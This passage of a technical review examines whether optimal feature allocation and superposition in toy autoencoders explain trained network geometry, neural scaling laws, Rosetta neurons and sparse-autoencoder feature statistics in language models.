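In most settings, a typical training run did not produce the geometry that the analysis explains. But these percentages don't measure how many networks reached the minimum. To meet the criteria, networks of the first two types needed a spectral radius (roughly the factor by which an old input shrinks at each step) between 0.5 and 1. Among the networks with a ReLU at the output only, the best of 100 runs had a radius below 0.5 in seven of the 12 settings, so it would have failed the test. The table also doesn't give the losses of the networks that failed. Sharma and colleagues say that many linear networks with long delays converged to oscillating solutions with a higher loss. For the rest, we can't tell whether training stopped at a higher loss or found a different structure with a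 loss almost as low as the minimum.

Their main diagrams show selected networks, usually the best of 100. This is a sensible way to look for the minimum, since a failed run gives little evidence of where the minimum is. But the diagrams don't show what an ordinary run produces.

Using more hidden dimensions did not remove the failures. Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with 100 hidden dimensions to remember 75 features for two steps. All of them kept the interfering products negative on average, but in some the products that should have been positive were negative too. Where the ReLU outputs zero, a small change to the weights has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and does not correct the sign. With a leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, the products had the right sign on average in every network. This suggests that the zero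 gradient caused the failures, although changing the activation also changes the loss.

Many of these small networks therefore don't meet Sober's condition for leaving out the history, which is that many starting points lead to the same outcome. To explain why a particular network has its structure, we also need to know its starting weights or the course of its training.

### Sharing a neuron by accident

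Features can also share a neuron because of the random starting weights, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Lecomte calls this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features). Regularization (a penalty added to the loss) can cause it, as can noise in the neurons.

Suppose the penalty is $\gamma$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. While a feature's vector is short, the reconstruction error makes each of its weights grow in proportion to the weight's current size, and the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights above a threshold grow and the others shrink to zero, so each feature tends to end up on the neuron where its starting weight was largest.

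With $m$ neurons, two features start with the same favorite neuron with probability $1/m$. Half of the time their weights have the same sign, and interference drives the smaller one out. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\times\frac1m\times\frac12 = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

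For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Trained networks followed this trend closely.

In those experiments only one feature was active at a time, so sharing a neuron gave the same loss as using a separate neuron for each feature. If features are sometimes active together, separate neurons have a lower loss, but training may still not separate the features. Suppose one vector of a pair sharing a neuron tilts by a small angle $\theta$ towards an unused neuron. The overlap changes from $-1$ to about $-1 + \theta^2/2$, so the reconstruction error falls by an amount proportional to $\theta^2$, while the penalty rises by about $\gamma\theta$. For a small enough angle, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the shared neuron is a local minimum, even though moving one feature all the way to the unused neuron would lower the loss.

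The weights of such a pair look the same as those of a pair that formed because dimensions were scarce. Changing the width can distinguish the two explanations. If scarcity is the cause, sharing should stop once there are as many neurons as features, whereas accidental sharing declines only gradually, in proportion to $1/m$.

### What a Bayesian posterior selects

The failures above depend on the path gradient descent takes through the weights. A Bayesian posterior instead gives every setting $w$ of the weights a probability density, proportional to its prior density times $e^{-N L_N(w)}$, where $L_N$ is the average loss on the $N$ training examples. The total probability of a region of weights depends on its volume as well as its loss. A solution with a somewhat higher loss can therefore be more probable if a larger volume of the weights around it is almost as good.

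Chen and colleagues applied this to the autoencoder with six features and two hidden dimensions. They compared solutions by their free energy, which is minus the logarithm of a region's probability, up to a constant shared by all regions. For a region around a critical point with loss $L$, it is approximately

$$F \approx N L + \lambda\log N + c.$$

A lower free energy means a higher probability. The number $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds $L$ by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so a lower $\lambda$ means that more of the nearby weights have almost the same loss. In simple cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

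This network has 12 weights and 6 biases, 18 parameters in total. Rotating a hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss rises in the other 17 directions, so $\lambda = 8.5$. In a pentagon the sixth feature has a negative bias, which keeps its output at zero. Small changes to that bias and to the feature's two weights don't affect the loss, so the loss rises in only 14 directions and $\lambda = 7$.

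The hexagon's loss is lower than the pentagon's by 0.0205. Ignoring the constants $c$, the two free energies are equal when

$$0.0205\,N = 1.5\log N,$$

which happens at $N \approx 445$. Chen and colleagues also estimated the constants, which move the predicted switch to about 600. When they drew samples from the actual posterior, it switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. With the switch at 600, the formula gives odds of about 6 to 1 for the pentagon at 500 examples and 6 to 1 for the hexagon at 700. It is an approximation for large $N$, and below about 400 examples Chen and colleagues had difficulty classifying the samples.

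Each shape's expected loss doesn't depend on the number of examples, and the hexagon's is lower than the pentagon's. Yet with 500 examples, the posterior puts more probability on the pentagon. Even a learner that never gets stuck can therefore end up with a structure that doesn't minimize the loss, because the posterior doesn't depend on loss alone.

Chen and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started one set of runs close to a square to make the networks likely to pass through several critical points. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the plateaus matched the critical points they had calculated. One sequence went from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a positive bias for the dropped feature. At each step the loss fell and the estimated learning coefficient rose, as it does in the posterior when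 $N$ increases.

But Chen and colleagues never saw a network go from a pentagon to a hexagon. With 1,000 examples, the free-energy formula makes the hexagon more than 1,000 times as probable as the ordinary pentagon. The pentagon with a positive bias has the same learning coefficient as the hexagon and a 28% higher loss, so neither of the formula's two main terms favors it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step to a hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment, for example because weights with a high loss lie between the two shapes.

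They propose that every transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior, a claim they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their calculations support it for most of the transitions they observed and are inconclusive for two. But some transitions in the posterior have no counterpart in training, as the missing hexagon shows, so knowing which structure is most probable under the posterior isn't enough to predict where training will stop.

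### Large networks stop early

Nobody can calculate the minimum loss of a language model, but we can estimate how much further its loss would fall with more training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{P^\alpha} + \frac{B}{T^\beta}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). $E$ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is how much further the formula predicts the loss would fall if a model of that size had unlimited training data.

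The cost of training is roughly proportional to $PT$. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{P^\alpha} = \beta\,\frac{B}{T^\beta}.$$

The two exponents are similar, so the two terms are about equal. A developer who spends a fixed budget efficiently therefore stops training long before the loss levels off, because part of the budget is better spent on a larger model.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-analyzed the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling*. In their fit, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a loss of about 1.97, of which limited size and limited training each account for about 0.08. With the original constants, limited training accounts for about 0.16. Depending on the fit, the model's loss is 4% to 9% above what it would approach with unlimited data. Most of the loss comes from unpredictability that no model could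 remove, and limited training accounts for about half or more of the rest. Developers often train small models for much longer than this, but in the newer fit, ten times as much data reduces the loss from limited training only by a factor of about 2.3.

These extrapolations estimate the loss that training is approaching. If that limit is a local minimum, the model is even further from the global minimum.

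The step size, or learning rate, also keeps the loss above its minimum, because each training step uses a small random batch of examples and the gradient is therefore noisy. If the loss along one direction is $aw^2/2$ and the gradient noise has variance $s^2$, then with a small constant step size $\eta$ the weight keeps fluctuating around zero, and the average excess loss levels off at about $\eta s^2/4$. Reducing the step size at the end of training lowers this excess.

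The effect can be large in language models. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on 80 tokens per parameter with the step size reduced to zero than when trained on 200 with the step size reduced to a tenth of its peak. A checkpoint saved before the step size has fallen may therefore have a noticeably higher loss than the same model would have after a short final phase in which the step size falls.

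### What an approximate optimum can still support

How stopping training early affects a network's structure depends on where the excess loss comes from. If it comes from noise moving the weights around a single minimum, their structure may be almost the same as at the minimum. If it comes from some features still growing, the network will look as if it had dropped them, as can happen in linear networks.

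For example, suppose a feature in the toy autoencoder has a dimension to itself. With a bias of zero, its loss is $Ip(1-\ell)^2/3$, where $\ell$ is the squared length of its vector, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \frac{8Ip}{3}\,\ell\,(1-\ell).$$

If two equally important features both start at $\ell = 0.01$ and one is ten times rarer than the other, the rarer feature has only reached 0.016 when the more frequent one reaches 0.5. Optimizers for language models usually rescale the step for each weight, so the delay may not be proportional to rarity in those models.

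When features are very sparse, the relative margin between sharing and dropping is wider, about a factor of 99 at $p = 0.01$, so even a rough optimum would determine the structure. But very sparse features also take longer to learn, so training is less likely to get that close. We can't check the margin condition directly in a language model, because we know neither its minimum loss nor the best loss of the alternative structures.

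Near a boundary in a phase diagram, two structures have almost the same loss, so locating the boundary in trained networks requires losses very close to the minimum. Numerical predictions can be tested with losses further from the minimum. In the linear attention layer with five input dimensions and 20 examples, changing the multiplier by $\delta$ from its optimum of 0.77 adds $6.5\,\delta^2$ to a loss of 1.15. If the layer implements a gradient step and its loss is within 1% of the minimum, its multiplier must therefore be within about 0.04 of the optimum. In the two-head softmax layer, however, the loss hardly changes as $\omega$ approaches zero, so a near-optimal loss barely constrains the value of $\omega$.

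Some results about geometry hold even when the loss isn't at a minimum. For example, features divide into perpendicular blocks whenever the capacities sum to $m$, as they nearly did in the autoencoders that Ivanov and colleagues trained. Anyone who knows the feature vectors can check this condition by adding up the capacities.

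## Can optimal feature allocation explain neural scaling laws?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss of language models in which one term falls as a power of the number of parameters. The fit doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law or why the exponent has the value it does. If much of a model's loss comes from features that it stores badly or not at all, the way it divides its dimensions among features could explain both. In the toy autoencoder, how the loss scales with model size depends on whether features share dimensions.

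### If features don't share dimensions

Rank the features by frequency, and suppose that feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i = c\,i^{-a}$, where $a$ is above 1. A network of width $m$ keeps the $m$ most frequent features and drops the rest. A rare dropped feature costs about $p_i/3$, so the loss is

$$L \approx \frac c3\sum_{i>m} i^{-a} \approx \frac{c}{3(a-1)}\,m^{-(a-1)}.$$

The loss follows a power law because the frequencies do, and its exponent is $a-1$. At $a = 1.5$, halving the loss takes four times the width. If the frequencies fall exponentially instead, the loss does too.

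Earlier models in which a network learns discrete features or skills in order of importance include Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) and *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). The same reasoning applies to the amount of data. If a network learns a feature after seeing it a fixed number of times, then $T$ examples are enough to learn the features with $p_i$ above some multiple of $1/T$. There are about $T^{1/a}$ of these, so the remaining loss falls as $T^{-(a-1)/a}$, or $T^{-1/3}$ at $a = 1.5$.

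However, this allocation is not optimal in the ReLU autoencoder when features are rare and independent, because storing one more feature in the direction opposite to an existing one lowers the loss. The calculation above therefore describes a linear network, or one with a penalty that prevents features from sharing a dimension.

Letting features share dimensions changes the exponent only if the number of stored features grows faster than the width. For example, with two features per dimension, the dropped features start at rank $2m$ instead of $m$, which lowers the loss by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at $a-1$.

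### If the network stores every feature

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue that the exponent is close to 1 when a network stores all its features. To see where this number comes from in a simple case, suppose that exactly one feature is active at a time, every feature vector has length 1, and every overlap has absolute value $\kappa$. The smallest possible $\kappa$ is the Welch bound, which is about $1/\sqrt m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$.

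With a bias of $-\kappa$ on every output, an active feature of value $x$ gives an inactive output of at most $\mathrm{ReLU}(\kappa x - \kappa)$. This is zero, because $x$ is at most 1. The active feature's own output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\kappa)$, which is too low by at most $\kappa$. The loss is therefore at most

$$\kappa^2 \approx \frac1m.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the frequencies, because the error is the same whichever feature is active. Doubling the width halves the bound at any value of $a$, compared with a 29% reduction at $a = 1.5$ for a network without sharing.

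The bias greatly reduces the loss. Without it, if half the overlaps are positive, interference would add about $n/6m$ to the loss. With 10,240 features in 100 dimensions, that is about 17, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only $1/3$.

Equal overlaps are possible for at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors, so Liu, Liu and Gore divide the features into two groups. The most frequent features, about $m^2/2$ of them, have overlaps of around $1/\sqrt m$ and contribute a loss proportional to $1/m$. The remaining, rarer features may overlap heavily. In the worst case, their loss is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as $(m^2)^{-(a-1)} = m^{-2(a-1)}$.

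### The toy experiments

To test both cases, Liu, Liu and Gore trained the ReLU autoencoder on data with an average of one active feature per input. They used the weight decay coefficient to switch between the cases. A positive coefficient gives ordinary weight decay, which limits sharing. For negative coefficients, they replaced weight decay with a rule that pushes every feature vector towards length 1 at each training step, which keeps all the features stored.

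Their largest networks had $n = 10{,}240$ features and between 8 and 1,024 hidden dimensions. With a coefficient of 0.1, the networks stored close to $m$ features, and the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. With a coefficient of $-1$, the networks stored every feature and the loss was close to a power law for all three frequency distributions. The fitted exponents were $1.01 \pm 0.05$ for exponentially falling frequencies, $1.0 \pm 0.1$ for frequencies proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, and $0.89 \pm 0.05$ for frequencies that fell linearly with rank.

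Smaller networks, with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, allowed a finer scan over $a$ and weight decay. In the nine settings closest to the ideal case without sharing, the exponent was close to $a-1$. In the networks that stored everything, about $m^2/2$ features had vectors longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was close to $\kappa^2$. The exponents in this regime fit a simple rule:

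$$\text{exponent} \approx \max\{1,\ 2(a-1)\}.$$

The loss thus falls as $1/m$ up to $a = 1.5$ and faster above that.

### Is the rule a property of the optimum?

Liu, Liu and Gore say that they did not solve the model and that the rule is an observation. The two-group picture doesn't imply the rule. If the loss is the sum of a term in $1/m$ and a term in $m^{-2(a-1)}$, the term that falls more slowly dominates at large widths, so the exponent should be the smaller of 1 and $2(a-1)$, whereas the rule gives the larger. They suggest that training determines which group dominates, but they can't predict where the change happens. When they repeated the experiment with 50 to 150 dimensions, so that $m^2/2$ always exceeded $n$, the exponent stayed near 1 for $a$ below 1.5 and rose less than the rule predicts for larger $a$.

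A mixed allocation can also have a lower loss than either case, at least when one feature is active at a time. The $m/2$ most frequent features each get their own dimension, and all the others share the remaining $m/2$ dimensions with overlaps of order $1/\sqrt m$. Such overlaps are possible for up to order $m^2$ features. The frequent features then cause no error. The others cause an error of order $1/m$ when active, and the probability that one of them is active is proportional to $m^{-(a-1)}$. The loss is the product of this error and this probability, so it falls as $m^{-a}$.

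| $a$ | Keep the top $m$ | Fitted rule, all features stored | Mixed allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| 1.8 | 43% | 67% | 71% |

(The table gives the reduction in loss when the width doubles.)

The minimum loss can't be higher than the mixed allocation's loss, so it must eventually fall faster than the fitted rule for $a$ between 1 and 2 and widths well above $\sqrt n$ but well below $n$. Either the trained networks were too small to show this, or training did not find the best allocation. Training may have moved the networks toward that allocation, since Liu, Liu and Gore suspect that the most frequent features have smaller overlaps, which shrink faster with width. When $a$ is close to 1, the total frequency of the sharing features hardly changes with width, and the mixed allocation's loss also falls roughly as $1/m$.

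Another objection is that weight decay, not the loss, determines whether features share dimensions in these networks. Liu, Liu and Gore partly answer this with their finding that, among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. The regime that stores every feature is therefore at least closer to the optimum.

For features of equal frequency, *Emergent phases of superposition* finds the number of stored features by minimizing an approximate loss. It treats interference as normally distributed noise and assumes that all stored features have vectors of equal length. The network stores every feature once its width passes a critical value that grows as $E\log(n/E)$, where $E = np$ is the average number of active features. Well above this width, the summed loss scales as $E^2/m$ up to a logarithmic factor, as Cowsik and colleagues also found. Well below it, dropped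 features account for most of the loss, which then depends only weakly on $m$. The $1/m$ law therefore holds only for networks that are wide enough for their data. With equal frequencies, it follows from minimizing the approximate loss and does not require weight decay.

Liu, Liu and Gore found that the loss was roughly proportional to $E$, while the later paper finds it roughly proportional to $E^2$. This may be because they studied different ranges of $E$. When features are almost always active alone, each active feature adds an error of order $1/m$, so the total grows as $E$. When many are active together, each one also suffers interference from all the others, so its error grows as $E/m$ and the total as $E^2/m$. The earlier experiments had between one and about seven active features on average, compared with 50 in the later paper's main example.

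### Language models

To apply the argument to language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treat each token as a feature. The last layer of a language model has one vector per token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden vector. Vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, while hidden vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters), no token's vector had a length near zero, so the models store every token.

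Language models train on the logarithmic loss instead of squared error. If the hidden vector points exactly along the correct token's vector, any overlap with another token's vector raises the other token's score. When the overlaps are small, the loss can be expanded in powers of them. The first-order term is the sum of the overlaps, which, according to Liu, Liu and Gore, depends on correlations in the language, not on the width. The second-order term is the sum of their squares, so the part of the loss that depends on width again falls as $1/m$.

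They checked three parts of this account:

- Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, for four tokenizers and four text collections.
- The mean squared overlap between token vectors falls roughly as $1/m$ across the models, though the data are noisy and they did not fit a line.
- The loss fits $C/m^{\alpha}$ plus a constant for each combination of model family and text collection, with $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$.

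In the Chinchilla models of Hoffmann and colleagues, the number of parameters $P$ grows with width $m$ as $m^{2.52}$, and the excess loss falls as $P^{-0.35}$. Combining these two fits gives a width exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$. This estimate and the earlier one are both close to 1, but each is about two error margins below it.

If tokens are the right features, these results are evidence against the account without sharing. At $a = 1$, keeping the top $m$ features gives a loss proportional to $\log(n/m)$. With 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would lower this loss by 18%, whereas a loss with an exponent of 0.91 would fall by 47%.

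But the features in the older models are skills or pieces of knowledge, not tokens, and there is no simple way to count how often a model uses them. An account without sharing can match an exponent of 0.91 by assuming that its feature frequencies fall with $a = 1.91$. The account with sharing makes a riskier prediction, because its exponent stays near 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions.

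The overlap measurement shows that the token vectors spread roughly evenly through the space, but not that training arranged them to reduce interference. Independent random directions in $m$ dimensions have a mean squared overlap of exactly $1/m$, so an untrained output layer would pass the same test. Shi and colleagues argue more broadly that measurements of the output layer don't identify what causes the loss to scale in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

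It is also unclear why language models would be in the regime that stores everything, since their developers don't push token vectors towards length 1. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that the logarithmic loss favors nonzero vectors even for unimportant tokens, because a negative overlap with other tokens keeps their scores low. They also suggest that these models have enough room for nearly perpendicular vectors, because $m^2/2$ exceeds the vocabulary size. Both explanations are conjectures. As further support, they cite nGPT, an architecture that keeps hidden states and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1 and trains faster than a standard transformer. This fits their account, but constraining all those vectors could speed up training for other reasons.

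### Width and depth

Within a model family, wider models are usually deeper too, so a fit of loss against width also includes the effect of depth. Liu, Liu and Gore reply that developers choose width and depth together. If developers balance the two well, the loss due to limited depth stays similar to the loss due to limited width, and the total loss still falls roughly as $1/m$. Liu, Liu and Gore don't derive how the loss depends on depth, so they can't predict the exponent for the number of parameters.

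A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), proposes that the loss is inversely proportional to depth. Combining the two laws gives an exponent for model size. With depth $D$, a transformer has roughly $P \propto m^2D$ parameters, and the excess loss would be

$$\frac Am + \frac BD.$$

For a fixed number of parameters $P$, this is lowest when $A/m = 2B/D$, so the best depth is proportional to the width. $P$ then grows as $m^3$ and the excess loss falls as $P^{-1/3}$, close to the measured exponent of 0.35.

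The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Chinchilla models don't have these proportions. The relation $P \propto m^{2.52}$ implies that their depth grew as about the square root of their width. The depth term would then fall as roughly $m^{-0.5}$, giving a combined exponent between 0.5 and 1. An exponent of 0.88 fits this range but doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Researchers can separate the two by varying width while holding the number of parameters fixed, which makes wider models shallower. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for 152 language-model shapes at twelve parameter budgets, but it relates the loss to a norm measured after training, not to a count of stored features. According to *Emergent phases of superposition*, the language-model experiments in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also support the $1/m$ law, but these two papers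 share authors with the original one.

### Other routes to the same exponent

Other mechanisms can also produce a loss proportional to $1/m$. If $m$ parts of a network each make an independent noisy estimate of the same quantity, the variance of their average is $1/m$ of the variance of a single estimate. Liu, Liu and Gore cite a model of this kind, and theories in which the $1/m$ law appears as the network grows on a fixed dataset. They reply that these results apply to networks with more capacity than they need, while language models have far more features to represent than dimensions.

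That is a reason to prefer their explanation for language models, but an exponent near 1 doesn't distinguish between the two. Averaging requires different neurons to do the same job, while superposition requires a shortage of dimensions. We could therefore test them by looking for a critical width, which simple averaging gives no reason to expect. *Emergent phases of superposition* describes an experiment in which Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a width that scaled as $E\log(n/E)$, the networks' loss leveled off because they dropped features.

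Most theories that don't involve sharing tie the exponent to a property of the data. Some treat a network as approximating a smooth function, so the exponent depends on how many dimensions the data vary in. In others, it depends on how quickly importance declines from one component to the next. These theories can therefore fit many observed exponents, and testing them requires measuring the relevant property of the data independently.

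### Training time

Superposition may also affect how fast the loss falls during training. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that has to multiply each of 1,024 features by a constant. For feature $i$, the constant is $i^{-b}$ and the frequency is proportional to $i^{-a}$.

Without superposition, the network has one adjustable number per feature and learns each separately. The error in feature $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_it}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the feature's frequency. By time $t$, the network has learned roughly the first $t^{1/a}$ features, and the rest contribute

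$$\sum_{i>t^{1/a}} i^{-(a+2b)} \propto t^{-(a+2b-1)/a}.$$

At $b = 0$, this equals the exponent that the account without sharing gives for the amount of data. Experiments matched the formula closely. At $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, the exponent is only 0.09, because at any time most of the loss comes from a long tail of features that the network has hardly begun to learn.

To create superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features through a fixed random matrix into as few as 128 dimensions and added a bias and a ReLU at the output. In the middle of training, the loss then followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. They explain that the random matrix mixes rare and frequent features, so the network learns all of them at similar rates. Later in training, the narrow network's loss levelled off above zero, while the full-width network's loss kept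 falling towards zero.

They measured the exponent of 1 but did not derive it, and they call its origin "mostly elusive." Their analysis of a linear version explains why the features might be learned at similar rates but doesn't produce the exponent, which appears only with the ReLU and bias. The random matrix is also never trained, so the network's allocation of dimensions is not an optimum of any kind.

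The exponent doesn't obviously carry over to language models. If the loss from limited training fell as $1/t$, ten times as much training would reduce it tenfold. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it falls by a factor of only about 2.3, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.36. *Universal one-third time scaling in learning peaked distributions* (2026), which shares two authors with the superposition study, proposes an exponent much closer to this value.

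### How many neurons have a feature to themselves?

An allocation argument can also predict how a network's internal structure changes with size. Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons. They ran two models on the same inputs and kept a pair of neurons, one from each model, if each was the other's strongest correlate.

Their model of the allocation assumes that feature $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The isolation $s_r$ of a feature is the ratio of its own signal to the interference from other features, in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. A network with $N$ neurons chooses the isolations to maximize

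$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r \le kN,$$

where $k$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings little benefit.

As in the capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues, features that receive a positive share must have equal marginal benefits at the optimum. The marginal benefit is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^\beta - 1$$

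up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. The network still represents the features beyond the cutoff, but only mixed together. For large networks, these isolations add up to roughly $r_0^\beta/(\beta-1)$. Setting this equal to the budget shows that $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

If a neuron recurs across models, and so counts as a Rosetta neuron, whenever its feature's isolation exceeds some fixed level, then the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Larger networks therefore have more Rosetta neurons, but these neurons make up a smaller fraction of the total.

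Dravid and colleagues found this pattern in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. The fitted exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total is about 60% lower. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number of matches showed no consistent trend with size, so the matching procedure alone doesn't produce the growth.

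This agreement is a weak test of the model, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately. Any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some $\beta$ above 1, and the observed range implies a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The power law itself follows from the assumption that importance falls as a power law.

The model's second prediction is easier to falsify. The average isolation of Rosetta features should grow as $N^{1-1/\beta}$, while the average for the other features should approach zero. As the Pythia language models grew, the output weights of Rosetta neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens, while those of the other neurons did not. In larger vision models, GPT-5.4 classified a larger share of Rosetta neurons and a smaller share of the others as responding to a single visual feature.

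These trends are in the predicted direction, but neither measure is the isolation $s_r$, so they don't test the predicted rate. With an exponent of 0.6 for the number of Rosetta neurons, the same $\beta$ requires their average isolation to grow as $N^{0.4}$. Estimating isolation directly in models of different sizes could check this without fitting another exponent.

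## Do the features of real language models have the statistics the toy models assume?

To apply the toy autoencoder's predictions to a language model, researchers have to estimate what the model's features are, how often each is active, how much each matters, and which ones occur together.

The two-feature calculation shows how these quantities enter a prediction. If features $i$ and $j$ are both active on a fraction $q_{ij}$ of inputs, with independent values there, the antipodal pair's loss is $(I_i+I_j)\,q_{ij}/6$. When feature $j$ is rare, dropping it costs about $I_jp_j/3$, so the pair has the lower loss if

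$$\frac{q_{ij}}{p_j} < \frac{2I_j}{I_i+I_j}.$$

For independent features the left side equals $p_i$, so the partner's frequency matters, while feature $j$'s own rarity cancels out.

When there are more features than dimensions, the same formula favors pairing the two features with the smallest $(I_i+I_j)\,q_{ij}$. Suppose three independent, equally important features with probabilities 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 must fit in two dimensions. Putting the two rarest on one line adds a tenth as much loss as pairing the rarest with the most frequent. So the toy network predicts that features share a line if they are rare, unimportant and seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues expected features in real networks to differ in frequency, importance and how often they are active together, and said they were far from a full theory of the resulting geometry.

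### How often is a feature active?

The most direct method is to label a property of the text, such as being in French, and count how often it occurs. This count doesn't depend on the network, but it covers only properties that someone thought to label and doesn't show that the network represents them. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's hidden vectors, can show that a property is readable from those vectors. Shi and colleagues place such readability near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature.

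Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features without naming them in advance. An SAE takes a hidden vector $h$ from the language model and computes a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. It then approximates $h$ by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero latent. Researchers treat each latent as an estimate of a feature, and the fraction of tokens on which it is nonzero as an estimate of $p$.

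Dividing the number of active latents per token by the total number of latents gives the mean firing rate:

| Source | Model and layer | Latents | Active per token | Mean firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Tolooshams | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 40 | 0.24% |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Gemma-2-2B, each of 26 layers | 16,384 | about 100 | 0.6% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 73,728 | 80–320 | 0.11–0.43% |
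| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 80–320 | 0.06–0.24% |

These averages are far below $4/7$, but the researchers chose them, so the sparsity measured with an SAE is partly an assumption built into the SAE. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained several kinds of SAE, including a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token. With $k = 40$, the mean firing rate of its latents would be 0.24% even on random noise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active latents by a factor of four, and the mean rate changed by the same factor.

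Differences in how often latents fire are more informative than the average. In *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one dictionary to several language models, a latent for the word "free" fires on 0.05% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents of Gemma-2-2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), such latents make up a significant proportion of the total and may correspond to genuine features. Dictionary training favours sparsity, so a latent that fires often anyway is better evidence about the model than one that fires rarely.

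None of these studies reports the full distribution of firing rates for a language model, and their artificial data reflect different guesses about it. Korznikov and colleagues draw firing probabilities from about 0.000003 to 0.06, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a power law from 0.0005 to 0.4 for 16,384 features before adding a hierarchy. Both are meant to be realistic, but their lower limits differ by a factor of about 160.

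This uncertainty may matter less for the toy prediction than it seems. If the partner is active on 0.24% of inputs, storing a rare independent feature alongside it is better than dropping the feature, unless the partner is more than about 800 times as important. If the partner is active on 10% of inputs, that threshold falls to 19 times. So over most of the plausible range, importance and co-occurrence determine whether the feature is stored.

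### How much does a feature matter?

Researchers estimate a latent's importance by setting it to zero and measuring how much the language model's loss rises. In the toy network, removing a perfectly stored feature with its own dimension raises the loss by $I_ip_i/3$ on average, so the average rise depends on the product of importance $I_i$ and frequency $p_i$. If removing either of two latents causes the same average rise, but one fires a hundred times less often, its importance is a hundred times larger, assuming both have similar values when active.

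The weight $I_i$ is also the same on every input, whereas the effect of removing a latent depends on the context. Knowing that a passage is in French helps to predict most words but helps little with a closing bracket. The effect of removing two latents together can also differ from the sum of their separate effects, for instance if either one is enough to identify the next word. A language model's latents therefore have no fixed importances to put into the toy formula, only averages over a chosen set of texts.

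*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows how much the estimates vary with the input. It scores all 425,984 latents of 26 Gemma-2-2B SAEs by comparing two versions of a prompt. Only latents whose activation differs between the versions can get a nonzero score, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example, or 2.5% to 7.3% of the total. The scores measure how much a latent matters for the difference between two prompts, not for the loss on ordinary text.

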